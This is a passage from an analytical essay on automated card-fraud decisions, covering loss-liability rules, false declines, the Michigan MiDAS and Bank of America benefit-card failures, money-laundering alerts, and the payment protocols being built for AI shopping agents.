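The right response after the stop depends on the system. When a broker's router stops, it sends no more orders, which is usually safe. But if a card system stops, every customer's payment is declined, so the issuer needs a fallback. It could return to the previous version of its model, or approve small payments without a fraud score, much as merchants once did under their floor limits, and accept some extra fraud until the repair is finished.

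## Statistical recourse: how losses are shared and errors corrected in bulk

Statistical recourse, the last of the four proposed conditions, relies on standing rules about who bears losses. Laws and network rules settle this for whole classes of card payments at once. An issuer can approve small payments without a fraud score during an outage only if it is already settled who pays for the extra fraud. Individual recourse, by contrast, is the affected person's right to reasons, a review and a corrected decision in their own case.

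Suppose a thief buys the $64 headphones with a stolen card. Under statistical recourse, the cardholder gets most or all of the money back, because a rule caps the cardholder's loss in advance. The cardholder never learns why the software approved the payment. If the bank instead refuses the cardholder's own purchase, statistical recourse means only that the bank may notice too many false declines and adjust its model, which may help next month's customers but not this one. Under individual recourse, the bank would have to tell the customer why it refused, have someone review the case, and approve the payment if the refusal was wrong.

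The two kinds overlap when a cardholder disputes a charge, since the issuer then investigates that particular payment. It investigates whether the cardholder made the payment, but has no duty to explain why its software missed the fraud.

### The $50 limit on credit card losses

Before 1971, an American cardholder could owe everything a thief spent. *Consumer Protection* (Dees, 1971) describes a man who left his Texaco card with a service station attendant the first time he used it. He did not report the loss, and four months later he got a bill for $570 of purchases he knew nothing about. The court made him pay, reasoning that Texaco had offered him a contract by sending the card and that he had accepted the printed terms by keeping and using it.

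Other courts looked at whether the company had been careful. One ruled against an issuer that had let 237 sales slips with false signatures pile up in 30 days. A cardholder's remedy therefore depended on which court heard the case and whether the cardholder could afford to sue.

The problem grew because banks were mailing out cards that nobody had asked for, and thieves could take them from mailboxes. Banks sent tens of millions of these cards between 1966 and 1970, according to *Plastic Capitalism* (Vanatta, 2024). In October 1970, Congress banned unsolicited cards and limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50 from January 1971. Time magazine called the limit a new incentive for companies to crack down on fraud, and estimated that thieves had taken $30 million from 15 major oil companies in the previous year.

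An issuer must meet several conditions to collect even the $50. Under the statute (2011 text on govinfo), it must have told the cardholder about the liability and how to report a lost card, and provided a way to identify the authorized user. The cardholder owes nothing for charges made after reporting the loss. In court, the issuer must prove either that the cardholder authorized the payment or that it met all the conditions.

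Dees predicted that very few cases would reach court, because $50 would not cover the cost of a lawsuit. Issuers would bear the losses and pass part of them on to merchants and consumers through higher charges. The law would thus replace a few large, unpredictable losses with a small cost for everyone.

### Debit cards and zero-liability promises

Debit cards have weaker protection. Under the federal regulation *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), the limits on a customer's liability depend on how quickly they report the problem.

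| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card is lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized payment | No fixed limit for payments made after the 60 days |

Suppose a customer notices on Monday that a debit card is missing but doesn't call the bank until the following Monday. The thief spends $100 in the first two business days and $600 after that. The customer can owe $50 of the first sum and all of the second, up to a total of $500. If a customer ignores a false charge on a statement sent on March 1 and the thief empties the account of $2,000 in May, the customer can owe the whole $2,000. In both examples, the bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented the later losses.

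The customer's liability depends only on how quickly they report the theft. According to the CFPB's commentary, no contract can raise it above these limits. A customer who was careless with the card owes no more than a careful one who reported equally fast, so the bank does not need to judge how careful the customer was.

Card networks go further and promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized use. *How Do Consumers' Fraud Experiences Vary with Their Financial Vulnerability?* (Routh and Toh, 2025) says that credit card customers typically get all their money back under these rules and that debit card customers may too. The promise is private, but the debit regulation gives it some legal force. If the customer's agreement with the bank sets a lower liability than the regulation does, the lower figure applies.

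### Fees that pay for expected fraud

Since fraud losses are fairly predictable in total, fees can cover them in advance. US rules cap the interchange fee on most debit payments from large issuers at 21 cents plus 5 basis points of the purchase, with another cent for issuers that meet fraud-prevention standards. For the headphones, this comes to

21 + (0.0005 × 6,400) + 1 = 25.2 cents.

On a $64 payment, the percentage part of the fee is worth 3.2 cents. Large issuers' own debit fraud losses averaged about the same amount in 2023, at 4.96 basis points, according to the Federal Reserve. The extra cent covers only part of the average 2.8 cents per payment that issuers spent on preventing fraud. But the fixed 21 cents was large enough that issuers responsible for 99.2% of the payments under the cap could cover their processing costs and fraud losses from the fee, even without the extra cent.

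Merchants pay this fee through their acquirers and also bear fraud losses of their own, which came to 8.75 basis points in 2023. With the 5 basis points in the fee, they bear 13.75 basis points, or 78% of all debit fraud losses. They recover some of this through their prices, so a customer who pays in cash may help pay for card fraud.

### Penalties for merchants with too much fraud

Networks also try to reduce the number of errors by penalizing merchants and banks whose fraud or dispute rates are too high. Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program, which began in 2025, calculates a monthly ratio for online payments:

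(fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments.

Under the rules Visa scheduled for April 2026, an American merchant is over the limit if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and they equal at least 1.5% of its payments. Visa then charges the acquirer $8 for each report or dispute, and the acquirer usually passes the charge on to the merchant. A shop with 100,000 payments and 1,600 reports and disputes would be at 1.6%, and the charge would be $12,800. Visa also holds each acquirer to a stricter limit across all its merchants, which gives the acquirer a reason to drop those with the highest rates.

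Visa supervises the shop in aggregate, through a charge tied to its ratio, so nobody at Visa needs to decide whether the shop should have accepted a particular order. But the ratio leaves out false declines, the genuine orders that the shop rejects. If the shop tightened its rules and turned away 200 fraudulent orders and 2,000 genuine ones, its ratio would fall to about 1.4% and the charge would disappear.

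### No reasons for a refused payment

American law gives those refused customers very little individual recourse. Regulation B, which carries out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons when they take "adverse action" against someone, such as rejecting a loan application. But the definition of adverse action in eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* generally excludes a refusal to authorize a payment at the point of sale. One example in the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, is a refusal because heavy use of a card in a short time suggests fraud.

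| What the credit card issuer does | Does it count as adverse action? |
|---|---|
| Refuses a payment because it suspects fraud | No |
| Refuses a payment because its authorization system is down | No |
| Refuses a customer's formal application for a higher limit | Yes |
| Closes one customer's account | Usually |
| Closes an account that is currently in default | No |
| Closes an account because of a past default | Generally |
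| Closes all accounts of one class | No |
| Closes accounts with low limits but keeps those with higher limits | Yes |

The regulation treats a purchase within the credit limit as the use of credit the bank has already granted, not as a new application. This explains why a refused purchase and a rejected loan are treated so differently, although the refused purchase can matter more to the customer at the time.

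The exemption for refused payments does not apply if the refusal amounts to closing the account, or to an unfavorable change in its terms that affects only some customers. A customer whose card has not worked for three weeks could argue that the bank has changed the terms. The bank could reply that the terms are the same and that it has refused each payment separately. The regulation does not mention temporary freezes, so the customer may have no right to the bank's reasons when they would be most useful.

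A practical argument for the exemption is that a precise reason shown at the checkout could teach a thief how to get the next payment through. The argument is weaker against explaining the refusal later in the cardholder's banking app, where a thief who has only the card number would not see it.

### Ross Anderson on who pays for fraud

Refund rules can also reduce fraud if they make the party that controls security pay for its failures. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, makes this argument from disputed cash withdrawals. American banks had to refund a customer unless they could show that the claim was false. British banks insisted that their systems did not make such mistakes, and customers had to prove the bank wrong, which they could hardly ever do because the bank held the records.

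In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Anderson wrote that American banks had suffered much less fraud than banks in countries with the opposite rule, including Britain, while spending less on security. The American rule looks more expensive for banks, but he thought they spent the money more effectively because they could not blame the customer. Banks that could dismiss complaints became careless, and criminals eventually took advantage. The American rule did invite false claims, but in 1993 Anderson estimated that these cost an average bank only about $15,000 a year.

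One reply is that the countries differed in more than their liability rules, so the rules may not explain all of the difference in fraud. Another is that false claims have become a bigger problem now that customers can easily dispute online purchases. The British refund rule for bank transfer scams provides better evidence on whether liability rules affect fraud, because it changed who paid on a known date. After the change, the firms that had had the most fraud improved the most.

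The American card record is harder to reconcile with Anderson's argument. American law still puts the burden of proof on the bank, yet in-person debit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard is many times higher than card fraud in Europe. This is possibly because the bank refunds the cardholder but does not bear the loss itself, whereas Anderson's argument depends on the bank doing both.

### Who bears debit card fraud losses

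Federal Reserve figures show that American issuers now bear a smaller share of fraud losses than they used to. Each party's losses relative to spending are its share of losses multiplied by the total fraud rate.

| | Share of losses, 2011 | Share of losses, 2023 | Basis points of spending, 2011 | Basis points of spending, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | 3.0 | 8.8 |
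| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% | About 0.1 | 3.8 |

Total losses more than doubled relative to spending, but issuers' own losses hardly changed. Issuers spent more per payment on fraud prevention in 2023 than in 2011, which may partly explain why their losses stayed flat. Merchants' losses rose largely because more purchases moved online, where merchants bear most of the cost of fraud.

The rise in cardholders' share of fraud losses is the most serious problem for the claim that statistical recourse protects them. Prepaid cards account for some of the rise. Their holders bore 56% of the fraud losses on those cards in 2023, or $1.76 for every $100 spent. The published rates imply that prepaid cards made up about 1% of the spending in the survey but roughly two-fifths of all cardholder losses. Without them, cardholders' share would have been about 15%, still more than eight times the 2011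 figure.

When Hayashi excluded prepaid cards, cardholders' losses still grew relative to spending between 2021 and 2023, both in person and online. For in-person payments on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the loss rate fell by 1.0 basis point for merchants and 0.2 for issuers, but rose by 0.8 for cardholders.

It is unclear how this can happen when the networks promise zero liability. The legal limits alone would allow it, since a cardholder can owe up to $50 even after a prompt report, and the average fraudulent debit payment on those networks was $71. Some customers may have reported too late, or their banks may have rejected their claims, but the Federal Reserve's data do not include the reasons. The data also cover only large issuers and exclude cash machine fraud, so they do not represent American cardholders as a whole.

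### Losses among people with little money

A $500 loss annoys some people and causes others to miss a rent payment. Routh and Toh used a national survey to compare financially vulnerable and financially resilient people. They called people vulnerable if they could not cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent, and resilient if they could cover it and could also live for three months without their income.

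| | Financially vulnerable | Financially resilient |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced credit card fraud in 2023 (cardholders only) | 22% | 17% |
| Experienced other financial fraud in 2023 | 11% | 7% |
| Bank account fraud victims who lost money at first | 77.8% | 63.0% |
| Bank account fraud victims with losses they never fully recovered | 39.2% | 20.0% |

Among vulnerable people, 4.6% had unrecovered losses from fraud other than credit card fraud, compared with 1.6% of resilient people. Vulnerable people were more likely to experience such fraud, more likely to lose money when it happened, and less likely to recover all of it. About 22% of vulnerable victims spent 40 hours or more trying to get their money back, twice the share among resilient victims, so giving up sooner does not explain why they recovered less.

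These results do not show that the card rules treat poorer customers worse. The survey did not cover losses from credit card fraud, which has the strongest protection. It also combined unauthorized payments with scams in which the victim sent the money, and banks often do not have to refund those. If vulnerable people are scammed more often, they would recover less even if every bank treated all its customers alike. Routh and Toh also suggest that these customers may know less about how to claim, or that banks may treat them less favorably because of their low balances, but the data cannot separate these explanations. Unrecovered losses could also cause some of the vulnerability, since losing $500 to fraud can leave someone unable to find $400.

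The survey shows at least that a right to a refund is worth less to someone who has to spend a working week getting it.

### Unequal false declines

If an issuer watches only its average error rate, that rate can look harmless while one group bears most of the errors. Suppose an issuer wrongly refuses 0.1% of genuine payments overall, but the rate is 0.55% for a tenth of its customers and 0.05% for the rest. If each customer makes 150 payments a year and the errors are independent, about 56% of the smaller group will have at least one payment wrongly refused during the year, compared with 7% of the others.

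This could happen without anyone intending it. A fraud model compares a payment with typical behavior, so it may make more mistakes about people who have short account histories, move often or buy from unusual places. The public statistics can't show whether it makes more mistakes about particular racial or income groups. The Federal Reserve's debit figures exclude refused payments. Regulation B also bars lenders from asking customers about their race, religion or sex in most credit transactions, although it lets them do so to test their own compliance.

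Regulation B's ban on discrimination covers existing credit card accounts, so an issuer cannot legally refuse a payment because of, for example, the cardholder's race, even when it doesn't have to explain the refusal. But a cardholder who gets no reason and sees no one else's refusals has almost no way to discover the discrimination.

A group could once have relied on the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be illegal if it harmed a protected group without a legitimate business justification. An issuer would presumably have cited fraud prevention as its justification, but it would have had to defend its model. In April 2026 the CFPB removed this test and declared that the underlying law does not recognize such claims (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on July 21 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*).

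The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on October 29 to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the consumer group helping to represent them. Even if they win, the test will apply only to credit. Someone who pays with a debit or prepaid card is normally spending their own money, which is not credit under Regulation B.

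## Do the four conditions explain why automation was accepted?

A debit cardholder whose bank wrongly refuses a payment usually gets no reason and has no standing remedy, yet the practice continues. This is awkward for the idea that people accept automated card decisions because of the four conditions. Written out in full, the idea is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software decides on card payments without case-by-case supervision, and people accept this.
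2. These decisions meet the four conditions: fast feedback on errors, reversibility, limited stakes per decision and statistical recourse.
3. People accept the practice because it meets the conditions.
4. Therefore, people can accept the same practice in any other domain that meets them.

### One success and many possible causes

People accept automated card decisions in the sense that the law allows them and the parties keep using them. Whether the practice is justified is much less certain, because nobody has a sound count of false declines. So even if the argument works, it predicts what people will tolerate in other domains without showing that they should.

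Card decisions mostly meet the four conditions for wrong approvals but fail most of them for false declines. Feedback on false declines is scarce, and no rule compensates the customer, whose main protection is a second card. People tolerate false declines anyway, so either acceptance doesn't require all four conditions or people don't know enough about false declines to object.

Spam filters also suggest that people can accept automation without all four conditions. Email providers filter messages without a person reading each one, and nobody compensates a recipient who misses an important email. Being able to look in the spam folder seems to be enough for people to accept this.

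The claim that the four conditions led people to accept automation is the hardest to support. Card authorization has many other features, such as a deadline of about a second, and a single success can't show which features mattered. A better test comes from cases where automated crime detection ran without some of the conditions. These cases can show what went wrong without them, though not that the four conditions are sufficient.

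### Michigan's MiDAS

In 2011, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency and its contractors began developing software to decide as many parts of a benefit claim as possible, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The resulting system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), also decided whether people had obtained benefits by fraud.

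The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described five steps. MiDAS flagged a claim, sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided the case with logic trees (fixed sequences of if-then rules), sent a notice of the finding, and started to collect the money, which could mean intercepting tax refunds or garnishing wages. Staff could take over any step except creating the questionnaire.

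The district court noted that the rules required a finding of fraud if the claimant did not answer. Some claimants had little chance to answer. According to another opinion in the same case, the questionnaires did not explain why the claimant was suspected, some went to dormant online accounts because MiDAS was checking claims up to six years old, and others were never sent.

The system also relied on poor evidence. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing data, so the system often issued fraud accusations without all the information it needed. The agency also averaged wages over whole quarters. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaged over the quarter, the wages come to $500 a week, so the claimant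 appears to have been secretly working while claiming benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives results from partway through the agency's review of cases with some staff involvement. Averaged wages figured in 72% of the reversals reported at that point.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results of the state's review of 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that software alone had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The often-quoted 93% figure comes from an earlier, partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In most of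 the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud.

Even when an investigator was involved, 44% of the findings were not upheld on review, so a human reviewer would not necessarily have fixed the system. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure the effect of involving investigators.

A high rate of false alarms does not by itself make a fraud system unacceptable. Most of the cards flagged in the tests by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues were genuine too, but a false alarm on a card leads to a phone call to the cardholder, while one in Michigan could lead to a debt, a penalty and a lost tax refund.

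All four conditions were weak in Michigan. The agency relied on appeals to learn of its mistakes, but only about 7% of the fraud findings had gone through an appeal. Appeals were also slow, and the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The right to appeal gave claimants individual recourse, but it was of little use to those who had never seen the accusation.

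Repairing the damage took years. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and was still refunding more than $20.8 million two years later. A court gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement only in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused, the settlement covered only those who had to pay or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that a lawyer for the class said its members would recover more than they had lost.

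MiDAS also differed from card systems in ways the four conditions leave out. The agency collected money when it wrongly accused someone, and nothing forced it to decide within seconds. A finding of fraud depended on the claimant's intent, which wage records can't show. A card issuer mostly needs to know whether the cardholder made the payment, and the cardholder can usually answer that.

### Bank of America's claim filter

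The Bank of America case is closer to a controlled comparison because the bank changed its procedure on a known date while the cards and the law stayed the same. The comparison is still imperfect because fraud was rising sharply at the time.

During the pandemic, the bank paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for 12 states. When a cardholder reported a theft, an investigator could compare the transaction with the person's address and habits, look at footage from the cash machine, or call the cardholder. Reports surged in the summer of 2020. On September 28, the bank began running them through an automated filter, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). If a report met any of the filter's three indicators, the bank rejected it without further investigation and, for most of the following months, froze the account.

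One indicator was the use of a PIN. Every claim about a cash-machine withdrawal triggered it, so Bank of America automatically rejected them all, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025). But a thief can copy a magnetic stripe and film someone entering the PIN, and California's cards initially had no chip to make copying harder. The bank was in effect applying the British rule that Ross Anderson had criticized in 1993, under which customers had to prove their bank wrong.

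The filter decided complaints about payments, rather than whether to approve the payments themselves. The bank had therefore automated the remedy that makes automatic approval of payments tolerable. By June 2021 the bank had used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 claims from people the CFPB counted as wrongly denied. It also reversed more than 11,000 refunds in California that it had granted after an investigation.

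Cardholders went weeks, and sometimes months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. To regain access, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state employment agency, which had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week. In August 2020, the agency was resolving 1% of its calls. The bank had not told the agency about the filter. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press.

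The bank called the fraud it faced "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history", according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. By January 2021, California's auditor put fraudulent benefit claims at nearly $10.4 billion. In an internal presentation in September 2020, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume.

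A court order in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred the bank from considering the filter's results for the Californians the order covered. In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022), the regulator of national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank did not admit or deny the CFPB's findings. The CFPB's order bars the bank from rejecting these claims or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter. The order also required refunds, a lump sum for harm from the freeze, and an individual review for people who could prove larger losses.

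In August 2026 a federal judge ruled in the case that the bank must face trial on the claims of more than 100,000 Californians, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026) reports that the ruling leaves open whether the bank acted with "malice or oppression". The law firm represents the cardholders.

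Reversibility and recourse were the conditions most clearly missing. The stakes also rose, from one disputed withdrawal to the whole account balance and future benefits. Complaints gave the bank feedback, but it treated them as evidence against the people who complained. It also avoided paying a refund each time it rejected a claim. Californians could not choose a benefit card from a competitor, because the state had contracted only with Bank of America.

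### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also use software to look for money laundering (disguising the criminal origin of money), but people still review its alerts. If the activity looks suspicious, an American bank must report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, an industry survey, found that the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017, filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, and employed more than 14,000 people on this and related compliance work. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If 4% of all the reports led to one, about one alert in 625 would have resulted in an inquiry.

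The other 624 were not necessarily mistakes, since investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that they use the reports heavily. Of the investigations the US tax agency's criminal division opened that year, 11.7% began with a filing under the same law, usually a suspicious activity report. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of users found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, although FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

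Those figures count the reports behind investigations. A bank needs to know how many of its reports were right, which can be a very different number. FinCEN lists five FBI programs whose subjects appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or about 0.4% of the 4.8 million that financial institutions filed. The true share of useful reports must be higher, because other agencies use them too and a report may help years later. But a bank can't tell which of its own reports were useful.

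*Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback because law enforcement agencies mostly do not record how they use the reports banks file or whether those reports affected the outcome of a case. GAO was still calling for better information on results in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024).

Customers also lack recourse, because federal law forbids a bank to tell them about a report, so an innocent customer can't correct it. Banks also have a financial incentive to report too much. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025 for breaches of the law, while an unnecessary report costs a bank little beyond the work of preparing it. With a large *L* for missing a crime and a small *C* for a false alarm, a bank will report activity that is probably innocent.

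A bank has weeks to file a report, which gives a person time to review it. This could explain the human role as well as poor feedback could, so the case does not establish that people stay involved wherever feedback is poor. The reviewers don't learn whether they were right either, so their review does not make up for the missing feedback.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programs on their effectiveness, not only on technical compliance. Regulators will find effectiveness hard to judge while so few outcomes are known. More automation could make this harder. A specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to produce more reports, but "not necessarily better" ones.

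### Rival explanations

At least four other features could explain why automated card decisions were accepted: no person could have answered in time, the firm running the system paid for many of its errors, the software could only approve or refuse, and the harm was hard to see. The table compares the cases on the four conditions and these features.

| | Cards: wrong approvals | Cards: false declines | Michigan | Bank of America | Money laundering |
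|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator learns of its mistakes | Mostly | Seldom | Seldom | Yes, but it dismissed complaints | Seldom |
| Repair | Refund | Try another card | Took years | Took weeks or months | Customer can't ask for it |
| Harm per mistake | Small, with caps | Usually small | Often serious | Often serious | Varies |
| Standing rule on losses | Yes | No | No | Yes, but the filter overrode it | No |
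| Time for a person to decide | No | No | Yes | Yes, with enough staff | Yes |
| Operator pays for its mistakes | Partly | In lost business | No, it collected money | No, it saved refunds | Little, for false alarms |
| Range of actions | Approve or refuse | Approve or refuse | Accuse, fine and collect | Reject and freeze | Raise an alert |
| Visibility of the harm | High | Low | Low at first | Low at first | Low |
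| Result | Accepted | Accepted | Agency stopped it | Court and regulators stopped it | People review alerts |

Even if each of these eight features could only be present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations. The table has only five columns, which are too few to identify the right explanation, though they can provide evidence against a simple one.

The lack of time better explains why issuers automated their decisions than why others tolerated the results. Bank of America also argued that it had too many disputes to review individually, and regulators still penalized it. However, disputes are less urgent than payments at a till, since the law gives the bank at least ten business days to investigate.

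The cases fit well with the explanation that people accept automation when the operator pays for its mistakes. Michigan collected money by accusing people wrongly, and Bank of America saved money by rejecting valid claims. This explanation overlaps with statistical recourse but differs from it, because a cardholder can get a full refund at a merchant's expense. But the card record also gives a reason to doubt it, since American issuers' share of debit fraud losses has fallen by more than half since 2011 and people kept using their cards. Having to pay may do more to make a firm run its system carefully than to make the public accept it.

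An authorization system can only approve or refuse a transaction, which limits the harm one mistake can cause. It can't turn a false alarm into a debt and then collect it, as MiDAS could. But card issuers also freeze accounts, so they aren't limited to that choice. And banks still have people decide whether to file money-laundering reports, though that decision is just as narrow.

People may have accepted automation partly because its harm was hidden, and the evidence does not rule this out. MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for almost two years before the agency stopped. Most cardholders never see how often their bank refuses genuine payments, so they may accept automated decisions partly because they don't know the error rate. Issuers could test this by estimating their false decline rates through random release and publishing the results. If customers did not react, ignorance would be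 a less likely explanation.

The cases therefore support a weaker claim than the original argument. Automation failed in Michigan and at Bank of America, where people lost money they needed and had no quick way to get it back. Poor feedback alone did not have this effect, since automated card declines have continued despite poor feedback on false declines, and money-laundering monitoring has continued despite the same problem. The lack of reversibility and recourse seems to do the most damage, although two failures are a small sample.

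### Conditions that lawmakers built

Much of the protection against payment losses comes from law rather than from the nature of payments. Examples are the $50 limit on credit card losses and the British refund rule for bank transfer scams.

Congress set the main American liability rules in the 1970s, about two decades before banks installed neural networks, so the law already limited how much a cardholder could lose to the models' mistakes. This order gives some support to the view that the remedies helped make automation acceptable. It also suggests that lawmakers could create similar conditions elsewhere.

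Recourse also produces feedback. Cardholders have a reason to read their statements and report strange charges, because reporting them brings a refund. Issuers then train their models on those reports. A bank that makes complaints useless or risky should expect fewer of them and will know less about its own errors.

Other features come from the nature of card payments, and a law could not easily create them. Cardholders usually know whether they made a payment. The losses are financial, so they can be refunded, and there are so many similar decisions that the total loss is predictable as long as errors are not strongly correlated. Even if Michigan had passed a generous refund law, its wage records would not have shown whether a claimant meant to deceive anyone.

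A law is also not enough if banks don't follow it. The federal rules that protect other debit cardholders applied to Bank of America's prepaid cards too, but the bank stopped following them when claims surged.

### Other criteria for delegating decisions

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. MiDAS could run all four without a person, while money-laundering software does most of the gathering and analysis and leaves the choice of action to staff.

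They proposed judging automation first by its effect on the human operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, excessive trust and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the harm its errors cause. The last criterion corresponds to limited stakes, but the model has no counterpart to statistical recourse. It concerns the operator, while the person harmed by a fraud system's mistake is usually someone else.

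Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A money-laundering reviewer who never learns the outcome of their cases does not meet these conditions, however experienced they are. Poor feedback is therefore a reason to distrust unsupervised software, but also to doubt that a human reviewer would do better.

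*Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, separates prediction from judgment, which means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. A machine can make the whole decision if people can specify that judgment in advance. An issuer does this when it sets *L* and *C*, though a single value of *C* can't fit the rare customer whom a refusal harms badly. This suggests a fifth condition, that someone can state how bad each kind of mistake is before the system runs.

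Recent frameworks for AI agents pay more attention to who is in control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A bank employee who watches error rates would be close to an observer. But an agent's mistakes, like a fraud system's, may harm someone other than its user.

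MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, which draws on 30 interviews with executives in 2025 and 2026, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer. Risk is low when a wrong decision has little impact and is reversible, so risk combines two of the four conditions. The paper recommends automating decisions that are low on both while a person monitors patterns, which is aggregate supervision. For clear but risky decisions, it recommends firm limits and a person who manages exceptions. It recommends that people lead decisions that are both ambiguous and risky.

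One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026, is the example. It decided that an agent must never give a customer a wrong price, and it tries new agents on small groups first. Each agent has a named owner who is accountable for its results.

Ambiguity is a useful addition, and it would have raised doubts about MiDAS, since averaged wages are ambiguous evidence of fraud. But the briefing defines high risk by financial, operational or reputational impact and doesn't list harm to the customer separately. By that standard, a bank could have classed freezing an account holding a few hundred dollars as routine, even if the money was the customer's rent.

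## AI agents that shop and pay

A card issuer's fraud model estimates whether the cardholder made a payment. When an AI agent does the shopping, the cardholder may have started the purchase and still not want what arrives. Suppose a customer asks an agent for wireless headphones under $70 and it buys a wired pair for $64. The card is genuine, the account has enough money, and the shop ships what the agent ordered. The issuer is right to approve the payment because no thief is involved, even though the agent bought the wrong headphones.

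*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives a more expensive example. A customer gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family vacation. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The airline's own agent offers a deal that drops the checked bags, and the customer's agent accepts it. Every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, and the total stays within the budget.

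### How an instruction reaches the bank

An ordinary payment request carries no information about what the customer wanted. Payment and technology companies are now adding some of that information in different ways.

Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that only one particular agent can use. The agent also cryptographically signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can check which agent is visiting. These requests can include what the customer intends to do. In its partnership with OpenAI, Visa describes spending limits and approval thresholds that the customer sets. Software can enforce a limit, such as $70 for headphones, by checking only the price.

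Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, also uses tokens tied to agents. In *Building trust and security in agentic commerce*, Mastercard accepts that traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability no longer hold when agents act for users. It says the harder question is whether the agent's actions still reflect what the user intended, even when the payment is technically authorized.

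Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, comes closest to recording the instruction itself. It uses mandates, which are statements the customer signs cryptographically. A customer present at checkout signs the final list of items and the price. A customer who wants the agent to buy later signs the conditions in advance, such as the type of product, a price limit and an expiry date. A separate mandate can show the network and the issuer that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

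OpenAI and Stripe published their own protocol in the same month. Stripe issues a token that works only at one merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The token does not record why the customer wanted the product. OpenAI shelved the checkout inside ChatGPT earlier in 2026, according to Wagman.

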